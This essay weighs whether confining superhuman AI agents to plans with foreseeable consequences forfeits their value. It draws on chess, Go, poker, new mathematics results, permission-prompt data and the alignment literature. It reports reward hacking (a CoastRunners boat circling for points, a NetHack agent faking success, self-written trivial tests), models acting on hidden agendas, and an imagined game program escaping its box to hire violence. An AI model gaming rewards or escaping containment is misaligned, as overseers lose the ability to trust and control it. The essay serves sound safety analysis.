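# The tradeoff between foreseeable consequences and the value of delegating to superhuman agents

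## The argument that tight bounds remove the benefit

People who delegate a task to an AI agent that plans better than they do can confine it to actions whose consequences they foresee. This protects them from unpleasant surprises, but it may also rule out solutions that no human would have found, and those solutions may be the reason for using such an agent.

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffles their programmers, and that human criticism of a machine may have no effect until long after it is relevant. Companies that let AI agents write code, move money or run experiments now face this problem in practice.

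### Principals, agents and operating envelopes

Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here, the principal is the person or body that gives a task to an AI agent and bears the consequences. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts to reach a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. A superhuman agent plans and acts better in some domain than any human, including the people who set its limits. The domain can be narrow, as with a chess program that is superhuman at chess but can do nothing else.

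*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the classic economic results on delegation. Delegating saves the principal's attention, but it creates risk when the two parties want different things and the agent's behaviour is hard to monitor. It is worthwhile only when their preferences are close enough that the principal can safely leave decisions to the better-informed agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply this to AI. They think most current agents have no hidden agenda, though they cite laboratory cases of models that behaved as if they had one. They add that faulty training can lead an agent away from its principal's intent even without a hidden agenda.

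Requiring a person to approve every action before the agent takes it works badly when the agent is fast. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers, in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. But a decline is to be expected when anyone makes the same small decision a hundred times. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that review becomes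 harder still when agents act at superhuman speed or delegate to other agents.

So principals approve rules instead of actions. An operating envelope is a set of actions that the principal approves in advance, so that the agent may take them without asking each time. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. The agent may put a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It asks when the increase comes close to the cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international itinerary. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, ranks permissions from 0 to 4, and this kind of freedom begins at level 3. At level 2 a human still approves each consequential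 action.

An envelope can be wide enough that the principal has no idea what the agent will do, as when a purchasing agent is told to spend up to a million on whatever lowers the factory's costs. A *tight bound* is a limit meant to allow only actions or plans whose consequences the principal foresees. The definition includes plans because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Armesto and Kolb mention a user whose employer lets them draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but not do both in one workflow.

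They formally define an envelope as the set of all actions that fit the task, rest on admissible evidence, use a permitted method and have proper authority. Making any of these four conditions stricter can shrink the set but never enlarge it. A tight bound adds a fifth condition, that the principal foresees the action's consequences. The dispute is over how much value this condition removes from the set.

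### Why principals would want to foresee the consequences

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent to make behaviour with a high total reward more likely.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not want. For instance, an agent that writes the tests for its own code can score well by writing tests that almost any program would pass.

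Designers can correct a reward hack that they notice, but a strategy that nobody understands is harder to deal with. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of that name, that such a strategy may be good but new to humans, or it may be bad and score well only because the reward was wrong for that situation. They do not think people can in general tell which. This problem hardly arises in the board game Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder, people could safely call it brilliant once the program had won. A company that rewards an agent for profit or customer satisfaction has no assurance that a high-scoring strategy is a good one.

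A tight bound avoids the difficulty by excluding both kinds of strategy. Some of the alternatives also need foresight. A principal might let the agent act freely and shut it down at the first sign of trouble, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that someone must specify in advance what triggers an emergency switch, and that undoing an agent's work requires a known safe state to return to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrower limits among the ways to reduce danger, either a smaller scope of action or a planning horizon too short for complicated schemes.

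### The three premises

The case against tight bounds has three premises.

1. A principal cannot predict the solutions of an agent that plans better than the principal does.
2. Those solutions are what make the agent worth using.
3. A tight bound permits only what its author predicted.

Conclusion: a tight bound removes what made the agent worth using.

Premise 1 is an old idea. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. *Vinge's Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the general claim that whoever builds a superhuman player gives up the ability to predict its exact moves. One can still be quite sure who will win while being unsure of the moves, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is about this state.

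Premise 2 can be true to different degrees, depending on how much of an agent's value comes from unanticipated solutions. The argument as stated requires these solutions to account for nearly all of the value, so that a tight bound leaves the principal with an expensive agent that does very little. If they account for only a fifth, a tight bound removes a fifth of the benefit, and many principals would gladly accept that loss in exchange for safety.

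Premise 3 looks true by definition, but the word "predicted" can mean two things. It can mean that the principal thought of a plan before the agent proposed it, or that the principal can foresee the plan's consequences once it is proposed, even without having thought of it. A tight bound requires the principal to foresee a plan's consequences, but it does not obviously require the principal to have come up with the plan.

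Alignment researchers have met a more extreme form of the same difficulty. The entry *relevant limited AI* describes the open problem of finding an AI that is constrained enough to be much safer but can still do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. One of its examples is a system that may only output mathematical proofs. A simple program checks each proof, reports whether it is valid and discards it. Such a system has very few ways to do harm, but it is less clear what anyone would use it for.

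### Two replies

The reply from speed and scale is that premise 2 is false. On this view, much of an agent's value comes from foreseeable strategies, meaning plans the principal could have described beforehand but not carried out as quickly, cheaply or often. A chemist can describe in one sentence a plan to screen ten million compounds but could not carry it out in a lifetime. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write that merely automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans achieve. They also favour confining AI systems to well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources, and judge that this arguably gives up little value, because work such as curing diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

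That judgment only partly supports the reply, because a limit on tasks and resources is not yet a tight bound. A system with a fixed budget and a single disease to work on may still propose a treatment that works in a way nobody expected, and Shah and colleagues would presumably count that treatment among the benefits.

The reply from checking denies premise 3. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues hold that it is easier to evaluate plans than to generate and execute them. If so, a principal can allow any plan whose consequences are clear on inspection, whoever thought of it. Shah and colleagues give the example of software developers, who can often recognise that a test covers an important unusual case even if they would never have thought to write it. People may also look harder at plans than at single actions. In Anthropic's figures, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for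 approval and 3% of its individual permission requests. These figures do not show whether users reject the right plans.

Checking is a limited safeguard because the agent supplies what the principal checks. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on an old distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that picks the options and describes their merits can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. A principal in that position approves plans without foreseeing much of what they will lead to.

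The two replies are compatible, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept both in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper. They write that an agent whose strategies all make sense to humans could still work at a speed and scale that humans cannot match, and that it could also devise new strategies and explain to people why they would work. Neither reply refutes premise 1.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a principal can either confine an agent to known plans or leave it free. The confined agent yields 40, with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 instead, so its expected value is 0.999 × 40 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 39. The free agent yields 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 1,000 with probability p, so its expected value is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p.

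The free agent is the better choice as long as 100 − 1,100p is more than 39, that is, while p is below about 5.5%. The break-even point moves if known plans are worth more or less:

| Yield of known plans | Share of the 100 that lies outside known plans | Expected value of the confined agent | Free agent is better while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | about 79 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 60% | about 39 | 5.5% |
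| 10 | 90% | about 9 | 8.3% |

For a given size of disaster, the choice depends on how much of the value lies outside known plans and on the chance of disaster there, p. Someone who accepts the reply from speed and scale believes that most real tasks resemble the first row, while someone who accepts premise 2 in its strong form believes that they resemble the last. The reply from checking instead concerns p, because a principal who can reject bad plans lowers it without giving up the good ones.

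The size of the loss matters too. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000 and known plans again yield 40, the break-even point falls from 5.5% to about 0.7%. The strong version of premise 2 helps little at such stakes. Even if the only alternative were to use no agent, the free agent would be worth using only if p were below about 1%.

Estimating p is the harder part of the problem. If trials were independent and resembled real use, a principal would need about 53 in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that p is below 5.5%, and about 155 to be as confident that it is below 1.9%. Establishing the confined agent's 0.1% in the same way would take roughly 3,000 trials, and nobody would run that many trials of a plan that might end in catastrophe. Confidence in so low a figure has to come from understanding what the agent will do, which a tight bound offers, unlike a good track record.

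The example also treats the value outside known plans and the chance of disaster there as independent, but they may not be. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz conjectures that people can obtain the key benefits of superintelligence from systems too limited to cause a catastrophe. But he also describes high-risk domains, such as medical research, in which the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. In such a domain, value and risk would tend to rise together, so finding that most of the value lies outside known plans would not by itself be a reason to free the agent.

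## What can be predicted about an agent that plans better than you

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. No weaker player could have predicted all its moves, because anyone who could would have played as well as Deep Blue. The entry *Vinge's Principle* limits this argument for premise 1 to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without the help of a machine. A commenter objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. That is true but would take far too long. Principals can do something similar faster by running a copy of an agent in a test environment. They then learn what it does there, but they still have to work out what those actions would lead to in the real world.

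In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance.

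Chess gives an idea of how well a program can play by partly predicting a stronger one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, would rate each legal move. Stockfish searches through continuations, whereas the networks looked only at the current position and played the move with the highest predicted rating. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. But in a tournament among programs, its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) was 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish, a gap at which the weaker player is expected to score about 9% of the points. Smaller networks trained on a tenth of the games picked Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of positions.

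A player can predict most of a stronger opponent's moves and still lose nearly every game. Predictions based on past behaviour can also fail in new situations. When Ruoss and colleagues had a small network play a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

### The RandomBlue thought experiment

Under Vingean uncertainty, the uncertainty we have about an agent that plans better than we do, we can sometimes forecast the outcome better than the moves that produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, explained this in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) by imagining a randomised Kasparov, a player who picks moves at random using the probabilities you would assign to Kasparov's moves. Arbital, a reference website on AI alignment, has a version with Deep Blue.

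Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. In any given position, the spectator has the same forecast for both programs' next move, yet should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose to any decent player.

For example, suppose that in each position the spectator gives a total probability of 5% to moves that lose the game, because they look no worse than the others. RandomBlue then has a 5% chance of playing a losing move each turn, and its chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Deep Blue can see that most of those moves lose, so it avoids them. The spectator knows Deep Blue will do this but doesn't know which moves it will avoid, and can't express that knowledge in a list of probabilities for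 the next move.

The spectator should also react in opposite ways when the two programs play a surprising move. If the spectator expected move *x* and Deep Blue plays an unlikely move *z*, then Deep Blue rated *z* above every other move, including *x*. The move *z* probably has a merit that the spectator missed, so the spectator should become more confident that Deep Blue will win. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly drawn a move that the spectator had good reason to think poor, and its chances of winning have fallen.

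Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two objections that make the idea more precise. One pointed out that a player who moves completely at random is also unpredictable in its moves but predictably loses. Surprising moves are therefore evidence of skill only if one already knows something about how the player chooses them. Another correctly noted that the randomised player would never make a move to which the forecaster gave zero probability. The gap between the two programs therefore shrinks as the forecaster gets better at chess, and would disappear if the forecaster were perfect.

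### Five things a principal might foresee

"Predicting an agent" can mean predicting any of five things: a single action, the strategy it belongs to, the intended result, the side effects, or the worst harm that could result. The table compares four cases, the last of which is the purchasing agent from the introduction.

| Can one foresee ... | A chess program playing a novice | A friend driving a visitor to the airport | A patient taking a new drug in a trial | An agent told to lower a factory's costs |
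|---|---|---|---|---|
| the single action? | No | No, if the visitor does not know the city | Yes, one tablet each morning | No |
| the strategy? | No | Yes, take the quickest roads | Yes, the drug has a known target | Partly |
| the intended result? | Yes, the program wins | Yes, they arrive | No, hence the trial | Yes, costs fall |
| the side effects? | Yes, there are hardly any | Mostly | No | No |
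| the range of harm? | Yes, a lost game | Yes, at worst a crash | Yes, at worst the patient dies | No |

Side effects can be easier to foresee than the intended result. An oncologist may be almost certain that chemotherapy will make a patient's hair fall out but much less certain that it will cure the cancer. Someone can also recognise a strategy without knowing what it is for. In an example from Arbital, an engineer looking at an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, but not why.

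In Go, people foresaw the result but were wrong about the strategy. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, people had expected a strong opponent to take a visible lead in territory early. AlphaGo often did not, because its objective was to win by any margin.

The Deep Blue argument for premise 1 shows that people cannot foresee a better planner's actions, and often its strategies. But a tight bound requires them to foresee consequences, meaning the result, the side effects and the range of harm. In chess, a principal who lets Deep Blue play any legal move foresees that it will probably win and that nothing else of importance will happen. That permission meets the definition of a tight bound without weakening Deep Blue's play, even though the principal cannot predict its moves.

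So the case against tight bounds requires both premise 1 and tasks in which a principal who cannot foresee the solution also cannot foresee its consequences. The factory agent's task is a plausible example. The agent might lower costs by renegotiating a contract, or by switching to a supplier whose parts fail after two years. A principal who expects only that costs will fall has not foreseen the failures.

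Yampolskiy writes that most paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe or have bad side effects. He gives no argument for this. Even if it is true, it doesn't tell us how often an agent would take a bad path, because agents don't choose paths at random. He also concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. That doesn't follow from his proof, which is about predicting specific actions. We can't predict the moves of a chess program connected only to a board, yet it is about as safe as software can be.

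### Predicting, recognising and understanding

A principal who fails to predict a solution may still recognise it as good when the agent presents it, or understand it after it has worked. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studies these abilities with AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. In one of the paper's positions, most players would capture on the h-file with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

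The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns behind plans of this kind. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. Then they gave four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices in some of the positions. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

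This is good evidence that people can learn to understand some superhuman solutions they did not predict, but the study was small and its conditions were favourable. Its four players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had already discarded ideas that a second program could not learn. The study did not measure what share of AlphaZero's play a grandmaster could come to understand, and an ordinary player would presumably understand less.

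People can recognize that something works or is correct without understanding why. A clinical trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows its mechanism, and a program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid even if no reader follows it. People can also fail to recognize a good choice and understand it only later, as did the Go professionals who first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. A principal who has to approve a plan before the agent carries it out needs to recognize that the plan is good, whether or not they understand why. Understanding it afterwards is too late for that plan, though it may help with the next one.

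### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. The agent need not be smarter than they are. A program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them if it searches options they find hard to think about. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things involve programs like this.

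Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not knock the pieces over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player is containable, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can work through everything it might do and draw against it every time.

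Premise 1 therefore fails in domains that are simple and closed. If people may use machines, it also fails in parts of chess, since databases now contain the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. But these exceptions give little support to the tight bound. If people can predict an agent because they already know the best play, the agent can't offer a better solution, and its only advantages are speed and cost.

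Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls the opposite kind of domain *rich*, meaning the best known solution keeps improving with more computing power. A hard domain isn't necessarily rich. Guessing a long random password is extremely hard, but near misses give no hint of the answer, so a superhuman agent may do no better than a person. In a rich domain, superhuman performance strongly suggests that the agent is considering options nobody has thought of.

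It can be hard to tell whether a domain is closed. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. No tic-tac-toe program can do this, but the example shows that an agent's domain includes everything it can affect, whatever its task is called. The domain of a coding agent with internet access therefore includes everything it can affect online, as well as the codebase.

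In *strong* cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people do not, and it can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running cold river water over the house's surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because it relies on facts about the behaviour of gases that nobody knew then. To see that it would work, the person would need an explanation or would have to feel the cold air.

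An overseer in this position cannot recognise a good plan by inspecting it, and may not recognise a harmful one either. It is also hard to set a low limit on what the agent might achieve, and therefore on how much harm it might do. Some limits can still be set where a subject is well understood. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, chemistry is understood so well that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Nobody understands human psychology that well, so it is much harder to say what a superhuman agent could not persuade people to do.

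### The forecast depends on knowing the goal

Under Vingean uncertainty, people can foresee the result of a plan even when they cannot predict its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict the arrival if the friend wants him to catch the flight, is good enough at planning a drive, and knows the city.

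A commenter replied that this is not mysterious. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it, so the result stays the same while its actions vary with the weather. Similarly, a driver who misses a turn can take the next one and still reach the destination.

Forecasts of the result are weaker when the agent cannot correct its course. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks that the ball bounces off. An agent that only releases the ball cannot choose where it goes after that, however intelligent the agent is, though one that works the flippers can do much better.

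The condition about motive causes the most trouble. Let *g* be the probability that an agent pursues the goal its principal has in mind, and *s* the probability that it succeeds if it does. The probability that the principal gets the intended result is then about *g* × *s*, ignoring lucky accidents. In chess, *g* is practically 1, because the rules define winning and Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion by which it rated positions. A stronger program raises *s* and so makes a win more likely. If *g* is 0.9, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the probability of the intended result from 45% to about 89%, but no further increase in ability can raise it above 90%. In the other 10% of cases, greater ability makes the agent better at achieving something the principal did not want.

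For most real tasks *g* is below 1. Principals often cannot state exactly what they want, and Yampolskiy notes that they may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Even a well-stated goal may not be the one the agent acquires in training, as reward hacking shows.

An agent can also fail without pursuing any goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models from 2025 the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each. They split the models' errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Variance's share of the total error, which they call error-incoherence, rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Even among attempts at the same task, the longer ones had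 less consistent errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These findings are compatible with Vingean uncertainty because error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model whose error falls from 40 to 10 while its variance falls from 10 to 6 has become much more reliable, yet its error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 60%. Its principal can be more confident that it will succeed but is less able to predict how it would fail. The models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

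All the tasks in the study had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe none had a badly specified goal. They worry that where the goal is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Someone who knew such an agent's real goal could predict its behavior quite well, but a principal who was mistaken about the goal would confidently forecast the wrong behavior.

People trust experts whose actions they cannot predict. A patient who agrees to have an appendix removed could not say where the surgeon will cut, and would not recognise a good incision. The patient can still foresee the result, because the surgeon wants the operation to succeed, has the skill and has looked at the scans. The patient also has evidence for this. The surgeon has done the same operation hundreds of times, other surgeons can judge the work, and the consent form lists the common complications and the worst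 case.

A superhuman agent that has done a routine task thousands of times may deserve the kind of trust we give an experienced surgeon. On a new task it has no such record, and no person is skilled enough to judge it as one surgeon can judge another. The goal also tends to be vaguer. A patient who asked a surgeon only to "make me healthier" would know much less about what to expect than one who agreed to a specific operation.

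## How much value comes from solutions nobody anticipated

A superhuman agent's solutions may be unpredictable and still be worth little more than the ones people already have. According to Premise 2, the agent is worth using because of the solutions nobody can predict. Most of the evidence for this premise comes from games and, since autumn 2026, from mathematics.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board.

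*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the recollections of two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, says that Go players learn from a young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In London, the colleague explaining the game to DeepMind's staff paused, then said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers that the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

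Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo could produce such a number because it contained a neural network that had learned from expert games to predict human moves. The estimate is rough, because checking a probability that small would take tens of thousands of comparable positions.

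Opinion of the move soon changed. Silver says it turned out to be brilliant and helped win the game, and that players now consider such a move reasonable. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until the move convinced him it was creative.

The best available action can be one that experts would almost never choose and that the program's makers cannot explain at the time. If AlphaGo had needed a panel of professionals to approve each move, they would probably have rejected move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. How much the move was worth is less clear, because AlphaGo had already won the first game without it and went on to win the match 4–1. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, with the help of his move 78. Google rated both moves as 1 in 10,000 choices for a human, so people can find unanticipated solutions too, and a very rare move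 is not necessarily superhuman.

### AlphaGo Zero against an imitator

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared a player that imitates people with AlphaGo Zero, a new program that started with only the rules and had never seen a human game.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses the network to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to match the search results and the actual winner of the game, which makes the next search stronger. The program started with random play and completed 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

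The researchers trained a second network, with the same design as the self-taught one, to predict the moves in records of amateur games. The second network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught network was beating the second network within 24 hours of starting to train. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

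The team also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it against the older versions:

| Program | Did it start from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

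This is good evidence that a program that only imitates people falls far short of what is possible in Go. It doesn't show as clearly how much of the difference came from moves nobody would have thought of. The imitator had learned from amateurs, so it picked up some of their weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences people had worked out over centuries, before coming to prefer variations that were new to them. Its larger network chose the same move as professionals in 51.3% of positions, slightly more often than the smaller one, so playing better did not make it less like a human player. But as with the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues, the rate of agreement doesn't measure how much the other moves were worth.

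AlphaGo Master started from human games and used some hand-designed features, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Starting from human knowledge may have made Master somewhat weaker, but it still played far above human level.

### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

Developers often train a language model by having experts rate its answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the experts rate an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that it usually caps performance, since the agent cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. For example, raters who took move 37 for a mistake would have scored it badly, and training on their scores would have made such moves rarer.

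Silver and Sutton also think agents will have to run experiments and observe the results to move beyond the ways of thinking they learn from people. An agent that had learned to reason from the people of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one that had learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking through experiments.

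Their remedy is to reward agents for real outcomes. A developer can ask the user whether a cake was tasty instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would set the goal, and a neural network would choose and combine the measurements. The user's reported satisfaction would help correct the network when it got the goal wrong.

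The argument is plausible, but the ceiling is set by what people can recognise, which may be well above what they can do themselves. Someone who could never have found move 37 could still see who won the game. The ceiling is lowest when people must judge a strategy before seeing its results, as a principal does when setting a tight bound. Even an agent that had learned from real outcomes would meet the same ceiling if it could use only strategies whose consequences its principal foresaw.

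Rewarding real outcomes also has drawbacks. The outcomes come only after the agent acts, so somebody has to live with the bad ones. An outcome can also be a poor measure of what the user wants. A health assistant could lower a user's resting heart rate by recommending an unnecessary drug, and feedback would correct this only if the user noticed a problem.

### Brilliant strategies and reward hacks

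Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some were brilliant strategies and others were reward hacks. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both, because it favours whatever scores well, whether or not a human would have thought of it or wanted it.

One success is Libratus, a program that beat top poker players in 2017. It sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of only $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, and Libratus's opponents struggled to respond. They lost even though the researchers showed them all of the program's hands at the end of each day. Very large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

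One of the hacks happened in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The researchers rewarded an agent for its score and assumed that it would try to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Telling a hack from a success can take some work. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, so a success rate of 40% looked like a breakthrough. When the researchers examined the agent's behaviour, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations. This made monsters keep changing their appearance, and when one happened to look like the Oracle, the game's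 software recorded a success. The researchers suspected that earlier agents had missed this trick because they explored less effectively. If so, better agents will find more hacks as well as more good strategies.

Some surprising strategies improve results but carry more risk. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the war game *Diplomacy* in which players cannot talk to each other. When it played Germany, it built a navy and left its western border weak, which worked very well as long as France did not attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that experienced players would do better on average if they copied this opening. He still doesn't use it in full, because he hates throwing away a game he could have done well in. His caution may lower his average score in a board game, but a principal who could be ruined by one bad result has a much better reason to turn down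 a higher average.

### Open problems in mathematics

The case for premise 2 became stronger in autumn 2026, when AI solved problems that people had worked on for decades. One of them concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two square matrices with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many of these researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

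OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October the company released a method that reaches this exponent, and on November 24 a proof that no method can do better. For very large square matrices, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method, by about 5.2 with the best method of 2024, and by about 4.8 with the new one. If the exponent had been 2, the work would have grown only fourfold.

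The proof that nothing can beat 9/4 starts by supposing that a faster method exists. One could then use that method to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But these networks have a minimum size, so the faster method cannot exist. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the result about minimum size itself solved a problem that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out.

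On the same day, OpenAI released what Huiberts calls, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation. For one, the AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best way to meet a set of limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough of every nutrient. Such an algorithm is efficient, and the number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the data contain. The other solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a fairly short path along the edges of a many-sided shape always connects any two of its corners.

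Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that he ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a claim about large families of sets. OpenAI's November papers settled both conjectures. Premise 2 looks close to true for such problems, because people had already tried the strategies they thought promising without success.

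Some of the results were more surprising than others. Many researchers had expected a different matrix exponent. Huiberts writes that some researchers expected the Hirsch conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. The sunflower conjecture turned out to be true as proposed, so only the proof was new.

A surprising result can also have little practical value. Maier writes that the new exponent will not change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. Huiberts notes that the smallest shape in the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture has an astronomically large number of dimensions, and that linear programming software relies on tricks the conjecture does not cover. These results are extremely valuable to mathematicians, but a company that wants its deliveries planned more cheaply gains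 much less from them.

### From famous cases to a share of the total

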